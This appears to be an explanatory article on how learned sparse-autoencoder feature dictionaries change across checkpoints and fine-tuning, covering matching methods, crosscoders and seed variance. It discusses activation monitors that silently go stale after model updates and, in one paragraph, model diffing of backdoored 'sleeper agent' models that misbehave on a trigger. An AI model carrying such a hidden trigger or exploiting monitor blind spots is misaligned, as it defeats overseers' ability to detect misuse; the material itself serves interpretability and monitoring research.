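# Stability of Learned Feature Dictionaries Across Checkpoints and Fine-Tuning

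## What a feature dictionary is and how its features can change

A feature dictionary is a learned list of directions in a neural network's activations, the numbers it computes internally. Each direction is meant to stand for one concept, such as text in French or a request for something dangerous. Researchers build dictionaries to describe a network's workings in terms people can understand. Developers also use them, along with simpler classifiers that work on the same activations, to monitor language models for misuse. A developer fits such a detector to one version of a model and would like to keep using it after further training. How well that works depends on how much the directions, and the inputs that activate them, change between versions.

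### Activations, checkpoints and model updates

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes each token through a stack of layers. An activation is the vector of numbers that the model computes at one layer for one token. In a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, every layer reads from a running vector, called the residual stream, and adds its output to it. The residual stream has 4,096 numbers in Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta (Tsatsos, 2026, *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*).

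Activations depend on the input and on the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights at one point in training. The longest stage of training is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text and becomes a base model. Few developers publish checkpoints from the middle of this stage. *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) lists, in a table of open models, 154 checkpoints for each model in Pythia, a family built for research on training, and none for Llama 3, Gemma 2 or Qwen 3.

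Developers then change the base model in several ways. In supervised fine-tuning, they train it further to imitate example answers. This is a form of distillation if a stronger model wrote the examples. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, people or a program rate them, and training makes highly rated answers more likely.

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a form of fine-tuning that uses fewer computing resources. It leaves an original weight matrix unchanged and adds to it the product of two thin trainable matrices, which together are called an adapter. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, an adapter of rank 16 has about 131,000 trainable numbers, compared with 16.8 million in the matrix itself. The developer can keep the adapter separate or merge it into the weights. Quantization saves memory by storing each weight in fewer bits, often 4 or 8 instead of 16. QLoRA trains a LoRA adapter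 on top of a quantized model.

### Sparse autoencoders

A single number in an activation rarely has one clear meaning. The standard explanation is superposition, which Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, define as a network representing more features than it has dimensions. The directions for different concepts then have to overlap, and a complete list of them has more entries than the activation has dimensions.

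A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns such a list. It rewrites an activation x as a sum of a few directions out of many. Each entry i, called a feature, has an encoder direction eᵢ and a decoder direction dᵢ. The encoder computes how active the feature is:

fᵢ(x) = σ(eᵢ · x + bᵢ)

Here bᵢ is a learned offset and σ is a rule that makes most features exactly zero on any given token. The decoder then rebuilds the activation from the features that remain, starting from a constant vector c:

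x̂ = c + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

In the original recipe σ is the ReLU function, which replaces negative values with zero, and training minimises a reconstruction error plus a sparsity penalty:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x)

A larger λ leaves fewer features active but worsens the reconstruction. *Jumping Ahead* (2024) describes how an SAE can lower the penalty without becoming sparser, by shrinking all its feature activations and lengthening its decoder directions to match. Fixing the decoder directions at length one prevents this. Later designs change the rule for which features are active. TopK keeps the k largest values on each token and needs no penalty, while JumpReLU keeps a value only if it exceeds a learned threshold.

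The dictionaries in *Feature Drift* (Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues, 2026), for example, have 65,536 features, with 100 active per token. The usual measure of a dictionary's quality is the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), which is the squared reconstruction error divided by the total variance of the activations. An FVU of zero means perfect reconstruction.

In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) treat a feature as a pair made up of an encoder and a decoder. The encoder reads from the residual stream and determines whether the feature activates, and the decoder writes into the residual stream when it does. If all the decoder directions were at right angles to each other, the best encoder for a feature would point the same way as its decoder. When decoder directions overlap, the encoder has to point partly away from those of neighbouring features, or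 it will respond to those features too. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) shows the size of this effect, reporting a mean cosine similarity of 0.57 between a feature's encoder and decoder, where 1 means two vectors point the same way and 0 means they are at right angles. Some papers, such as *Sparse but Wrong* (2025), use "dictionary" for the decoder alone, while the broader usage includes the encoder, and this difference matters when judging whether a feature has changed.

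A feature is a product of this fitting procedure and may not match a unit that the network itself uses. Shi and colleagues call dictionary entries "latents" to leave that question open. Neurons are also candidates for such units. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that the neurons in a transformer's feed-forward layers are as sparse a basis as SAE features.

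### Linear probes and activation monitors

A linear probe is a simpler tool. A researcher collects labelled inputs, such as harmful and harmless requests, records the activation for each, and fits a linear classifier to predict the label. A few hundred labelled examples are enough. The probe's score is w · x + b, where x is the activation, w is a weight vector and b is an offset. As Tsatsos points out, the score depends only on the component of the activation along w, so changes to the activation perpendicular to w don't affect it.

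The encoder of an SAE feature has almost the same formula as a probe, but the two are trained differently. For a probe, someone chooses the concept in advance and supplies the labels. An SAE trains without labels, so it can find concepts that nobody thought to look for. Its features jointly reconstruct the network's activations, so what one feature represents depends on what the others cover. A probe has no decoder, and it can succeed on a property that the network never uses. Shi and colleagues note that many properties are linearly readable even in randomly initialised networks.

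An activation monitor is a probe or a dictionary feature that a developer runs in deployment to flag safety-relevant conditions. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) informed the misuse probes that Google already runs on user-facing versions of Gemini. Activation monitors are appealing largely because the model has already computed the activations, so the probe adds very little computation.

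A monitor is fitted to a particular checkpoint. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) describes an "implicit contract" in which the developer quantizes or fine-tunes the model, leaves the monitor frozen, and relies on the representation not changing. If the representation does change, the result is a stale monitor, one that was left unchanged after an update and has become less accurate. The usual measure of accuracy is the AUC, the probability that the monitor scores a random positive example above a random negative one, which is 0.5 at chance. The model's visible behaviour may not reveal the drop in accuracy, so a developer who does not measure it again may keep trusting the monitor.

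### What can happen to a feature

Further training can leave a feature in any of several conditions, and more than one can hold at once.

- It persists. The direction and the inputs that activate it stay nearly the same.
- It rotates. The same concept now lies along a different direction, and the angle or cosine similarity between old and new measures how far it moved.
- Its usage shifts. The direction stays useful, but different inputs activate the feature, or the same inputs activate it more or less strongly. Galichin and colleagues call this "feature drift".
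- It splits or merges. One feature in the old dictionary corresponds to several narrower ones in the new, as when a feature for the apostrophe gives way to separate features for the apostrophe in different contexts. Merging is the reverse.
- It appears. Xu and colleagues describe a gradual form of this in pretraining, where a feature that first responds to scattered, unrelated tokens comes to respond to a coherent group.
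- It vanishes. The concept no longer has a usable direction at that layer.

Simpler changes underlie these outcomes. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (Masip, van de Ven and colleagues, 2026) breaks every change in how a network encodes a concept into a rotation and a change of length. Rotation towards another concept's direction creates overlap, which makes both concepts harder to read. Shortening makes the concept fade, and at length zero it vanishes. The paper distinguishes this loss of readability from "readout misalignment", in which the information is intact but a readout fitted to the old direction recovers it badly. Refitting the readout fixes misalignment, but no later readout can recover a concept that has vanished from the layer.

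### A two-dimensional example

Suppose that a layer has only two numbers per activation and that the model represents two concepts there, French text along (1, 0) and legal language along (0, 1). A dictionary fitted to this model has one feature for each concept, with encoder and decoder both pointing along the concept's direction. A feature is active when its reading exceeds 0.5. Fine-tuning then moves French text to (0.6, 0.8), a vector of the same length, and leaves legal language where it was. Four sentences, two clear cases and two faint ones, give these readings from the old dictionary:

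| Sentence | Activation before | Activation after | French feature, before and after | Legal feature, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly French | (1, 0) | (0.6, 0.8) | 1 → 0.6 | 0 → 0.8 |
| Faintly French | (0.7, 0) | (0.42, 0.56) | 0.7 → 0 | 0 → 0.56 |
| Clearly legal | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | 0 → 0 | 1 → 1 |
| Faintly legal | (0, 0.7) | (0, 0.7) | 0 → 0 | 0.7 → 0.7 |

One analyst trains a new dictionary on the updated model and compares its decoders with the old ones. Describing the clearly French sentence with the two old directions takes two active features whose values sum to 1.4. A single feature along (0.6, 0.8) does it with a value of 1, so the sparsity penalty makes training favour the new direction. The new decoder's cosine similarity with the old French decoder is 0.6, an angle of 53°. The new feature is active on the same sentences as the old one and just as strongly,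 so the analyst reports a rotation with no change of usage.

A colleague keeps the old dictionary and runs it on the updated model. On the clearly French sentence, its two features have values of 0.6 and 0.8, which reconstruct the activation exactly. No direction seems to have moved. The French feature has become weaker and misses faint French, while the legal feature is now active on French text with no legal content. The colleague therefore reports a shift in usage. Both reports correctly describe the same change in the model.

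Comparing encoders gives another result. The French and legal directions now overlap, so the new legal encoder must subtract the French contribution. The encoders that separate the two concepts are (1.67, 0) for French and (−1.33, 1) for legal language. By this measure, the French feature has not turned and the legal one has turned by 53°, the opposite of what the decoders show.

Suppose two probes monitor the model, with weights (1, 0) for French and (0, 1) for legal language. After the update, the French probe still scores both French sentences above both legal ones, so its AUC stays at 1, but an alarm set at 0.5 now misses the faintly French one. Lowering the threshold fixes that. The legal probe scores the clearly French sentence at 0.8, above the faintly legal one at 0.7. This puts one of four pairs in the wrong order and cuts the probe's AUC from 1 to 0.75, which no change of threshold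 can fix. The legal probe got worse even though the direction for legal language did not change, because the direction for French now overlaps with the probe's weights.

### Changes in the model and changes in the description

The model changed in that example, but a dictionary can also change when the model has not. Shi and colleagues describe a case from Chanin and colleagues in which one concept occurs only together with a broader one, as the word "short" occurs only among words that begin with S. Suppose the two concepts have directions at right angles. The natural dictionary has a feature for each concept, and the word "short" activates both, for a penalty of 2. In an alternative dictionary, the "short" feature writes both directions and leaves the S feature inactive on that word. The reconstruction is equally exact, but the penalty drops to 1, or to 1.41 if it also counts the length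 of the decoder direction.

If someone fits the natural dictionary to one checkpoint and the alternative to the next, the "short" feature will appear to have rotated by 45°, and the S feature will appear to have lost part of its usage. Both would look like effects of training even if the checkpoints were identical. Conversely, a real change will not show up in the features if it falls in the part of the activation that the dictionary fails to reconstruct.

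Researchers therefore need to distinguish changes in the model's representation from changes only in the dictionary's description of it. As one control, they can fit several dictionaries to the same unchanged model to measure how much the description varies on its own. They can also run one frozen dictionary on both checkpoints, which rules out refitting as the cause of any difference. A rotation may then appear as a shift in usage, however, as with the French sentences. When two dictionaries are fitted separately, feature 512 in one need not correspond to feature 512 in the other, so researchers either match the features afterwards or fit one dictionary to several checkpoints together. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) takes the joint approach with crosscoders, and *Learning to Read Out* (2026) does so with dictionaries that span checkpoints.

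## Matching features between two dictionaries

Two features can resemble each other in several ways. Their decoders may point in similar directions, they may activate on the same tokens, or removing either one may change the model's output in the same way. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, write the first two similarities as follows, with a prime for the second dictionary:

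decoder similarity: sᵢⱼ = dᵢ · d′ⱼ

activation similarity: ρᵢⱼ = E[fᵢ f′ⱼ] / √(E[fᵢ²] E[f′ⱼ²])

The decoder vectors have length one, and E is an average over tokens. Activation similarity is 0 when two features are never active on the same token and 1 when their activations are proportional. Neither similarity constrains the other, even if both dictionaries reconstruct perfectly. Two narrow apostrophe features may write the same direction on different tokens, which gives a decoder similarity of 1 and an activation similarity of 0. Features for two concepts that always occur together but have orthogonal directions can have a decoder similarity of 0 and an activation similarity of 1.

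The similarity of two features' effects on the model's output depends on both their activations and their decoders. If the output is a linear function of the model's activation vector, this similarity equals ρ, the similarity of the features' activations, multiplied by the cosine between the two decoders' effects on the output. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) recommends reporting how many matched pairs pass a test of effect on the output, along with how many have a high decoder cosine.

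Decoder similarity also assumes that both models use the same coordinates. Two checkpoints of one model have activations of the same width, but further training can rotate the whole activation space. Activation similarity only requires running the same text through both models. The five methods in use differ in which of these quantities they hold fixed.

### One frozen dictionary on both models

The cheapest method trains nothing. It feeds activations x′ from the updated model into the old dictionary:

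fᵢ(x′) = σ(eᵢ · x′ + bᵢ),  x̂′ = c + Σᵢ fᵢ(x′) dᵢ

Feature 512 is the same feature on both models because its encoder and decoder have not changed. The models can still differ in how often and how strongly the feature activates, and in how well the dictionary reconstructs their activations. Researchers summarise these differences with three measures.

The first is FVU, here with x̄′ as the mean activation:

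FVU = Σ ‖x′ − x̂′‖² / Σ ‖x′ − x̄′‖²

An FVU of 1 is no better than always predicting the mean. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) notes that FVU can exceed 1 when a reconstruction is worse than the mean. A few extreme activations can greatly worsen the average. In *SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) found that their frozen dictionaries failed on activations of unusually large norm, which made up under 1% of the total and came mostly from special tokens such as the marker that opens a text. They left these activations out of most evaluations. Such exclusions are common. According to *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), the published Gemma Scope and Llama Scope dictionaries exclude start, end and padding tokens, while Qwen Scope filters out large norms without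 specifying the threshold. FVU figures from papers with different exclusions are not comparable.

Cross-entropy recovered measures whether the reconstruction preserves what the model needs. The researcher replaces the activation with its reconstruction, lets the later layers run, and records the loss on next-token prediction. *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) gives the standard formula:

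CE recovered = (H_zero − H_SAE) / (H_zero − H_orig)

H_orig is the loss with the original activations, H_SAE the loss with reconstructions, and H_zero the loss with the activations set to zero. A score of 1 means the reconstruction leaves the loss unchanged, and 0 means it is as bad as setting the activations to zero. Scores near 1 are easy to get because zeroing the activations raises the loss so much. For Mistral-7B-Instruct, Kissane and colleagues report an original loss of 1.70 and a zero-activation loss of 10.37, so a dictionary that raised the loss to 1.80 would still score 98.8%. They call the zero baseline "very unrealistic". The raw increase in loss is more informative.

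The third measure is the overlap of active features. Galichin and colleagues run the same token through both models, take the set of features active in each, and compute

overlap = |A ∩ A′| / |A ∪ A′|

If two sets of 100 active features per token share 50, their overlap score is 50/150, or 0.33. A low score could mean that the model now uses different features or that the dictionary no longer describes the model, so overlap should be reported with FVU, and the FVU has to be good before a low score can be attributed to a change in features. Both models also have to be run on the same text. Galichin and colleagues change one thing at a time, first switching the base model from ordinary text to chat text, then replacing it with the chat model on chat text.

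A frozen dictionary can show that a feature persists, has stopped activating, or is used differently, though an apparent change in use may really be a rotation of the feature's direction. It cannot show a new feature because its set of features is fixed. A new concept either adds to the reconstruction error or appears as an unfamiliar combination of old features.

### Two dictionaries, paired afterwards

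A dictionary trained on the updated model alone can contain new features, but its numbering has no relation to the old one. The usual remedy is a one-to-one pairing π that maximises the average similarity:

π* = argmax_π (1/m) Σᵢ cos(dᵢ, d′_π(i))

The Hungarian algorithm finds the best one-to-one pairing of features between two dictionaries without trying every possible pairing. Researchers can compute the pairing from the decoders or from the encoders. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, do both and count a feature as shared only if it has the same partner in both pairings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each. They call the remaining features orphans.

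The 0.7 cut-off is based on their first comparison, of two dictionaries for the same model, in which the similarities formed a high group and a low group. EleutherAI, where both authors work, explained that this cut-off excludes over 99% of the features whose encoder and decoder pairings disagree. That justification is specific to those dictionaries. Where similarities are spread evenly, a small change in the threshold greatly changes the number of matched features.

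A small invented case shows how the pairing works and where it fails. Suppose that the old dictionary has features for French text, apostrophes and percent signs. In the new one, the apostrophe feature has split in two and the percent feature is gone. The decoder cosines are:

| | New: French text | New: apostrophe in contractions | New: apostrophe in possessives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old: French text | 0.95 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
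| Old: apostrophe | 0.04 | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| Old: percent sign | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.12 |

Three features in each dictionary can be paired in six ways. The diagonal pairing has the highest total, 0.95 + 0.68 + 0.12 = 1.75. The second-best pairing, which matches the old apostrophe feature to the possessives feature, totals 1.66. At a threshold of 0.7, only the French text feature counts as shared. The analyst reports that two of the three old features vanished and two new ones appeared, although only the percent feature is gone and the apostrophe feature has split into contractions and possessives. At a threshold of 0.65, the apostrophe feature matches the contractions feature, but the possessives feature still counts as new. The algorithm must give every feature a partner, and the only one left for possessives is the percent feature, with a score of 0.12.

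A cosine of 0.68 is about what a two-way split should produce. If an old direction lies midway between two new ones at right angles to each other, its cosine with each is 1/√2, or 0.707. With three mutually perpendicular new directions, the cosine is 1/√3, or 0.577. Suvorikova and colleagues derive the same numbers for activation similarity. When narrower features divide up a broad feature's tokens, each one's similarity to the broad feature is the square root of its share of the broad feature's energy (mean squared activation). Under a cut-off of 0.7, an even three-way split fails, while an even two-way split barely passes, and a slight rotation can cause the old feature to be counted as lost.

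Allowing a feature to have several partners fixes this. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) counts any decoder cosine above 0.5 as a match and treats more than one match as a sign of splitting. This rule correctly classifies the apostrophe feature as split and the percent feature as unmatched. In one comparison with a larger dictionary, 57.0% of a small dictionary's features had more than one match.

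Suvorikova and colleagues replace the pairing with a transport plan, a table Pⱼₖ that divides each old feature's share of the total energy among the new features. The plan minimises Σ cⱼₖPⱼₖ, where the cost cⱼₖ = 2(1 − ρⱼₖ) is low for features that activate together. Each row must add up to the old feature's share and each column to the new feature's share. They also add a small term that smooths the plan. In one pair of dictionaries for a tiny story-writing model, the plan assigned 98.75% of the energy of a feature for words such as "mom" and "dad" to a single counterpart, but that energy made up only 54.76% of the counterpart's total, an asymmetry that labelling the pair "shared" would hide.

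The choice of score can matter more than the threshold. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, compared dictionaries trained on images of handwritten digits. In one configuration, 48.28% of features had some decoder partner above 0.7, but only 1.74% met Paulo and Belrose's stricter rule. A stability percentage is therefore hard to interpret without its matching rule.

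Whether two old features may share a partner usually matters less. The Hungarian algorithm, which doesn't allow sharing, has a running time that grows with the cube of the number of features, and EleutherAI needed 8 hours and over 300 GB of memory to match 131,000 features. Many researchers instead match each feature to its nearest neighbour, which allows sharing. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) found that the two methods select almost the same set of matched features, with an overlap of 0.978.

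*Features have life history. And we should care* (2026) trains a dictionary at each checkpoint in a long series and matches features between neighbouring checkpoints if their activations have a similarity of at least 0.5. A feature's lineage is an unbroken chain of these matches, so errors accumulate along it. If each comparison missed 5% of the features that had persisted, only 36% of persisting features would still have an unbroken lineage after 20 comparisons.

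Separately trained dictionaries can show features that persist, rotate, appear or vanish, and they can also show splits if the matching rule allows a feature several partners. However, dictionaries trained on the same unchanged model already differ when training starts from different random weights, so some features that seem lost are still in the model. A large rotation can also push a feature's cosine similarity with its successor below the matching threshold. In the two-dimensional example, the French feature had a cosine of 0.6 with its successor and would count as an orphan, although both were active on exactly the same sentences.

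### A second dictionary started from the first

A warm start removes the randomness by copying the old dictionary's weights and continuing training on the updated model's activations. Feature i keeps its number, and its rotation is

rᵢ = cos(dᵢ, d′ᵢ)

Adapting an existing dictionary also takes much less training than starting from scratch. Kissane and colleagues adapted a Mistral-7B dictionary with 5 million tokens and got quality comparable to training from scratch with 800 million. Xu and colleagues do this across a whole pretraining run, starting each checkpoint's dictionary from the previous one. Each dictionary then needs less than a twentieth of the usual training steps.

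Their justification is that activations change little from step to step. Suppose the gradient's norm is at most G, and moving the weights by some distance moves an activation by at most L times that distance. One step at learning rate η then moves an activation by at most ηLG, which is small if η is small. But this bound covers only one step. Two saved checkpoints may be a thousand steps apart, which makes the bound a thousand times looser, so continuity between them has to be assumed.

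*Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, by Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, uses warm starts to separate the effect of a new model from the effect of new text. The new models are "sleeper agents", trained to misbehave when a trigger appears in the prompt. One copy of the dictionary trains first on the sleeper agent's text with the old model's activations, and then on the same text with the sleeper agent's activations. Another copy switches to the sleeper agent's activations first and its text second. The features of interest are those whose cosine falls below 0.7 in the second step of both sequences, because they respond to each change even after training has accounted for the other.

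The method can show whether a numbered feature persists, how far it rotates, and how its activating inputs change. It is biased towards continuity because training begins at a solution that suited the old model and moves only as far as the loss pushes it. An old feature may therefore survive where a fresh dictionary would have divided the space differently. A feature's number can also stay the same while its concept changes. If a concept vanishes, training may reuse its slot for something unrelated, and the record will show one feature with a large rotation. Bricken and colleagues add that the entire representation could rotate during fine-tuning, lowering every rᵢ, without changing how the model works in any important way. Continuing to train the dictionary on the old model for the same number of steps would at least show how much rotation comes from extra training alone.

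### One crosscoder for both models

A crosscoder avoids matching by learning one set of features for several models at once. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced it, and Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, applied it to 32 checkpoints of a pretraining run. The same token goes through every checkpoint θ, giving activations x^θ. The encoder adds up evidence from all of them to get one value per feature, and each checkpoint has its own decoder:

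fᵢ = σ(Σ_θ eᵢ^θ · x^θ + bᵢ)

x̂^θ = c^θ + Σᵢ fᵢ dᵢ^θ

In the original design, training minimises

L = Σ_θ ‖x^θ − x̂^θ‖² + λ Σ_θ Σᵢ fᵢ ‖dᵢ^θ‖

The definition of "same" is now activation on the same tokens, and the direction is free to differ between checkpoints. The length of the decoder is free as well, and it carries the information about presence. Take a feature with activation 1 on the relevant tokens, and suppose that its concept contributes a vector of length s to the activation at one checkpoint. A decoder of length n in that direction costs (s − n)² in reconstruction error and λn in penalty. The total is lowest at

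n = s − λ/2, or n = 0 if s is below λ/2

If the concept is absent, s is zero, and any nonzero decoder length would increase both the error and the penalty, so training pushes the length to zero. If the concept is present, the decoder length grows with the concept's strength. With λ = 0.4, concepts of length 1 and 0.5 get decoders of length 0.8 and 0.3.

Ge and colleagues checked this interpretation with linear probes. At each checkpoint, they trained a probe to predict from that checkpoint's activations whether a crosscoder feature was active. The correlation between probe error and decoder norm averaged −0.867 across the features of one crosscoder, so probes tended to predict a feature better at checkpoints where its norm was higher. Because the labels came from the crosscoder itself, the test confirms that the norm tracks linear readability but not that the model uses the feature. Ge and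 colleagues define a feature's lifetime as the number of checkpoints at which its norm exceeds 0.3.

For two models, the usual statistic is the relative norm, which Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, write as

Δᵢ = ½ (1 + (‖d′ᵢ‖ − ‖dᵢ‖) / max(‖d′ᵢ‖, ‖dᵢ‖))

A feature counts as base-only if Δ is below 0.1, shared if Δ is between 0.4 and 0.6, and chat-only if Δ is above 0.9. This means the shorter decoder is at least 80% as long as the longer one for shared features, and at most 20% as long for base-only and chat-only features. Features with other values of Δ have no label.

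A crosscoder can therefore show features appearing and vanishing through their decoder norms, and rotation through the cosine between dᵢ and d′ᵢ. The French feature would have Δ = 0.5 and count as shared, and its 53° rotation would be recorded separately. Shifts in usage are harder to represent because the basic design gives each feature a single activation for all checkpoints. If a feature for harmful requests activates in more contexts after fine-tuning, the crosscoder may need a second feature for the extra contexts, and that second feature then looks new. The penalty also makes some concepts look absent when they are present. In the formula above, a concept of length 0.15 gets a decoder of length zero. Minder and colleagues identify this and a related artefact as sources of spurious chat-only features. Ge and colleagues note that memory and computing requirements grow in proportion to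 the number of checkpoints.

### An affine map between the two activation spaces

The last method addresses the possibility that the whole space has turned. It learns a map from each model's activations to the other's, using the same text and no labels:

x′ ≈ Ux + u,  x ≈ Vx′ + v

Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, fit both maps together by minimising the squared error in each direction, plus a penalty that makes a round trip return to its starting point. They worked with models of different sizes, but the formulas apply equally to two checkpoints. Applying the old dictionary to Vx′ + v and mapping the result back gives a new dictionary for the updated model:

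encoder: Vᵀeᵢ, with offset bᵢ + eᵢ · v

decoder: Udᵢ

The old features keep their index numbers, as with a frozen dictionary, but their directions change with the activation space. A researcher can measure the transferred dictionary's FVU, or pair its decoders with those of a dictionary trained on the updated model. This removes any rotation common to all features from the comparison, leaving only changes specific to particular features. The transferred dictionary still lacks any new features. A concept that cannot be read linearly from the old activations appears only as error in the map.

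The danger is that the map also absorbs changes that matter. In the two-dimensional example, a linear map reproduces the effect of fine-tuning exactly:

U = [0.6 0; 0.8 1],  V = [1.67 0; −1.33 1]

The transferred encoders are the same ones required for a fresh dictionary. Every feature therefore matches its successor with a cosine of 1, and the comparison shows no change, even though the concepts of French and legal language now overlap and the old legal probe has lost accuracy. If U could only rotate the space, it would keep the two concepts at right angles and could not fit both, so the remaining error would reveal the overlap.

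## Repeated dictionary training and separately trained models

The overlap between dictionaries from two checkpoints is hard to interpret without two baselines. The first is the overlap between two dictionaries trained on the same unchanged model, which shows the most agreement the method can produce. The second is the overlap between dictionaries from two separately trained models, which shows how much agreement arises without shared weights, only because both models learned to predict similar text.

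### Dictionaries that differ only in their random seed

Dictionary training starts from random weights determined by a number called the seed. Paulo and Belrose trained two TopK dictionaries with 32,768 features on a feedforward layer of Pythia-160M. Both runs used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, and only the seed differed. Under their strict rule, which checks both encoders and decoders, the dictionaries shared 42% of their features. For dictionaries with 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%.

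Training more dictionaries reduces the share of unmatched features only slowly. With nine dictionaries for the Pythia layer, about 35% of the features in any one of them still had no counterpart in the other eight. Many of these unmatched features are intelligible. One activated on abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, and its description predicted its activations with a score of 0.865 out of 1, yet the feature paired with it in the other dictionary had a similarity of only 0.10. Paulo and Belrose attribute the mismatch to the training loss, which has many local optima, so the starting point influences which one training reaches.

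*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* trains 96 TopK dictionaries on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features and 64 active per token. For each feature, it counts how many of the other 95 dictionaries contain a decoder match of at least 0.7. The average feature reappears in about 75% of runs. About 52% of features are "stable", meaning they reappear in at least 95% of runs, and about 10% are "unstable", reappearing in at most 5%.

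Unstable features contribute little to reconstruction. They activate on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable features, so four unstable features were removed for every stable one. Removing the unstable features still did much less damage to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's next-token predictions. In automatically written descriptions of the features, the word "substring" appears in 38.9% of those for unstable features and 11.3% of those for stable ones, while "phrase" appears in 4.1% and 32.0%, respectively. But these averages come from ordinary web text, where a feature for a rare but dangerous topic would barely affect them.

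A feature with a good description may not recur. On a GPT-2 with random weights, the same procedure produced few features that were stable across seeds, but automatic descriptions could still score highly.

### What raises or lowers the agreement

The number of active features (k) has a large effect on stability. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained three TopK dictionaries at each of three sparsity levels on layer 3 of Pythia-70M. Each dictionary had 8,192 features and was trained on 1 billion tokens. They counted a feature as stable if it had a decoder match of at least 0.7 in both other runs. About 64% of features were stable at k = 64 and 56% at k = 128, but only 3.4% at k = 256. Most features at k = 256 were dead, meaning they never activated, but even among the live ones only about 16% were stable. Pythia-70M's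 activations have 512 dimensions, so with 256 features active the sparsity limit barely constrains which directions the dictionary uses.

Stability also depends on the activation function and the length of training. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, a ReLU dictionary with about 62 active features was 81% stable and had almost no unstable features, but its FVU was 0.167, compared with 0.108 for TopK at k = 64. JumpReLU fell in between, with 3.4% of features unstable and an FVU of 0.116 at 58 active features. As training increased from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the unstable share of the TopK dictionary fell and then levelled off at about 8%.

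Dictionary size has no consistent effect on stability across seeds. Paulo and Belrose found less overlap in larger dictionaries. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* reports that increasing the size from 16,384 to 65,536 features reduced the unstable share from 21.9% to 8.8% in layer 4 of GPT-2 but raised it from 6.2% to 46.8% in layer 7 of Pythia-160M. Seed stability measured in one setting therefore cannot be assumed to hold in another.

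Dictionaries trained on different amounts of data can also share few features, even when the model is the same. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compares dictionaries trained on random samples of activations from layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B with dictionaries trained on 500 million tokens, using Paulo and Belrose's rule to count shared features. For BatchTopK, which applies the limit of k on average over a batch of tokens, 2.2% of features were shared at 5 million tokens, 16.9% at 25 million and 28.9% at 50 million. For ReLU dictionaries, the figures were 28.4%, 41.1% and 47.3%. Reconstruction came close to that of the 500-million-token dictionaries with much less data, so a good FVU does not show that the features have stopped changing. In two of the paper's three example pairs, the matched features have the same index in both dictionaries,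 which would be very unlikely unless the runs started from the same random weights. Agreement would probably be lower with different seeds.

Studies of the same model can get very different results. Jedryszek and Crook also trained TopK dictionaries on layer 3 of Pythia-70M, with three seeds. Fewer than 2% of live features met the strict rule, and fewer than 10% had a decoder partner above 0.7. The second figure is far below the 64% that Lim and colleagues reported, and the matching rule does not explain the gap. Neither paper isolates the cause, but Jedryszek and Crook's dictionaries were twice as large, and Lim and colleagues gave every run the same data in the same order, which they say makes features easier to match.

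| Study | Model and dictionary size | What is measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B, 131,000 | Encoder and decoder pairings agree, both cosines at least 0.7 | 30% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160M, 32,768 | Same rule | 42% |
| *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* | GPT-2, 16,384 | Decoder match in at least 95% of 95 other runs | 52% |
| Lim and colleagues | Pythia-70M, 8,192, k = 64 | Decoder match in both of two other runs | 64% |
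| Jedryszek and Crook | Pythia-70M, 16,384 | Strict rule, live features, three seeds | under 2% |

### Whether better training can remove the disagreement

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that low agreement is avoidable. They report a mean cosine of 0.80 between matched decoders for TopK dictionaries on language-model activations. This conflicts with findings of low agreement less than it appears to, because the dictionaries of Lim and colleagues had a similar mean best-match cosine, 0.79, and about a third of their features still failed the stability test.

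The theoretical argument relies on a uniqueness theorem. Suppose every activation is an exact sum of at most k features, and no two combinations of k features produce the same activation. If the data cover enough combinations, any two dictionaries that reconstruct them perfectly must be identical, apart from the order and scaling of their features. TopK training enforces the limit of k and reduces reconstruction error towards zero. In a synthetic test with 16 true features in 8 dimensions, 3 of them active at a time, TopK dictionaries recovered the true directions with a mean cosine similarity of 0.97, compared with 0.63 for ReLU dictionaries.

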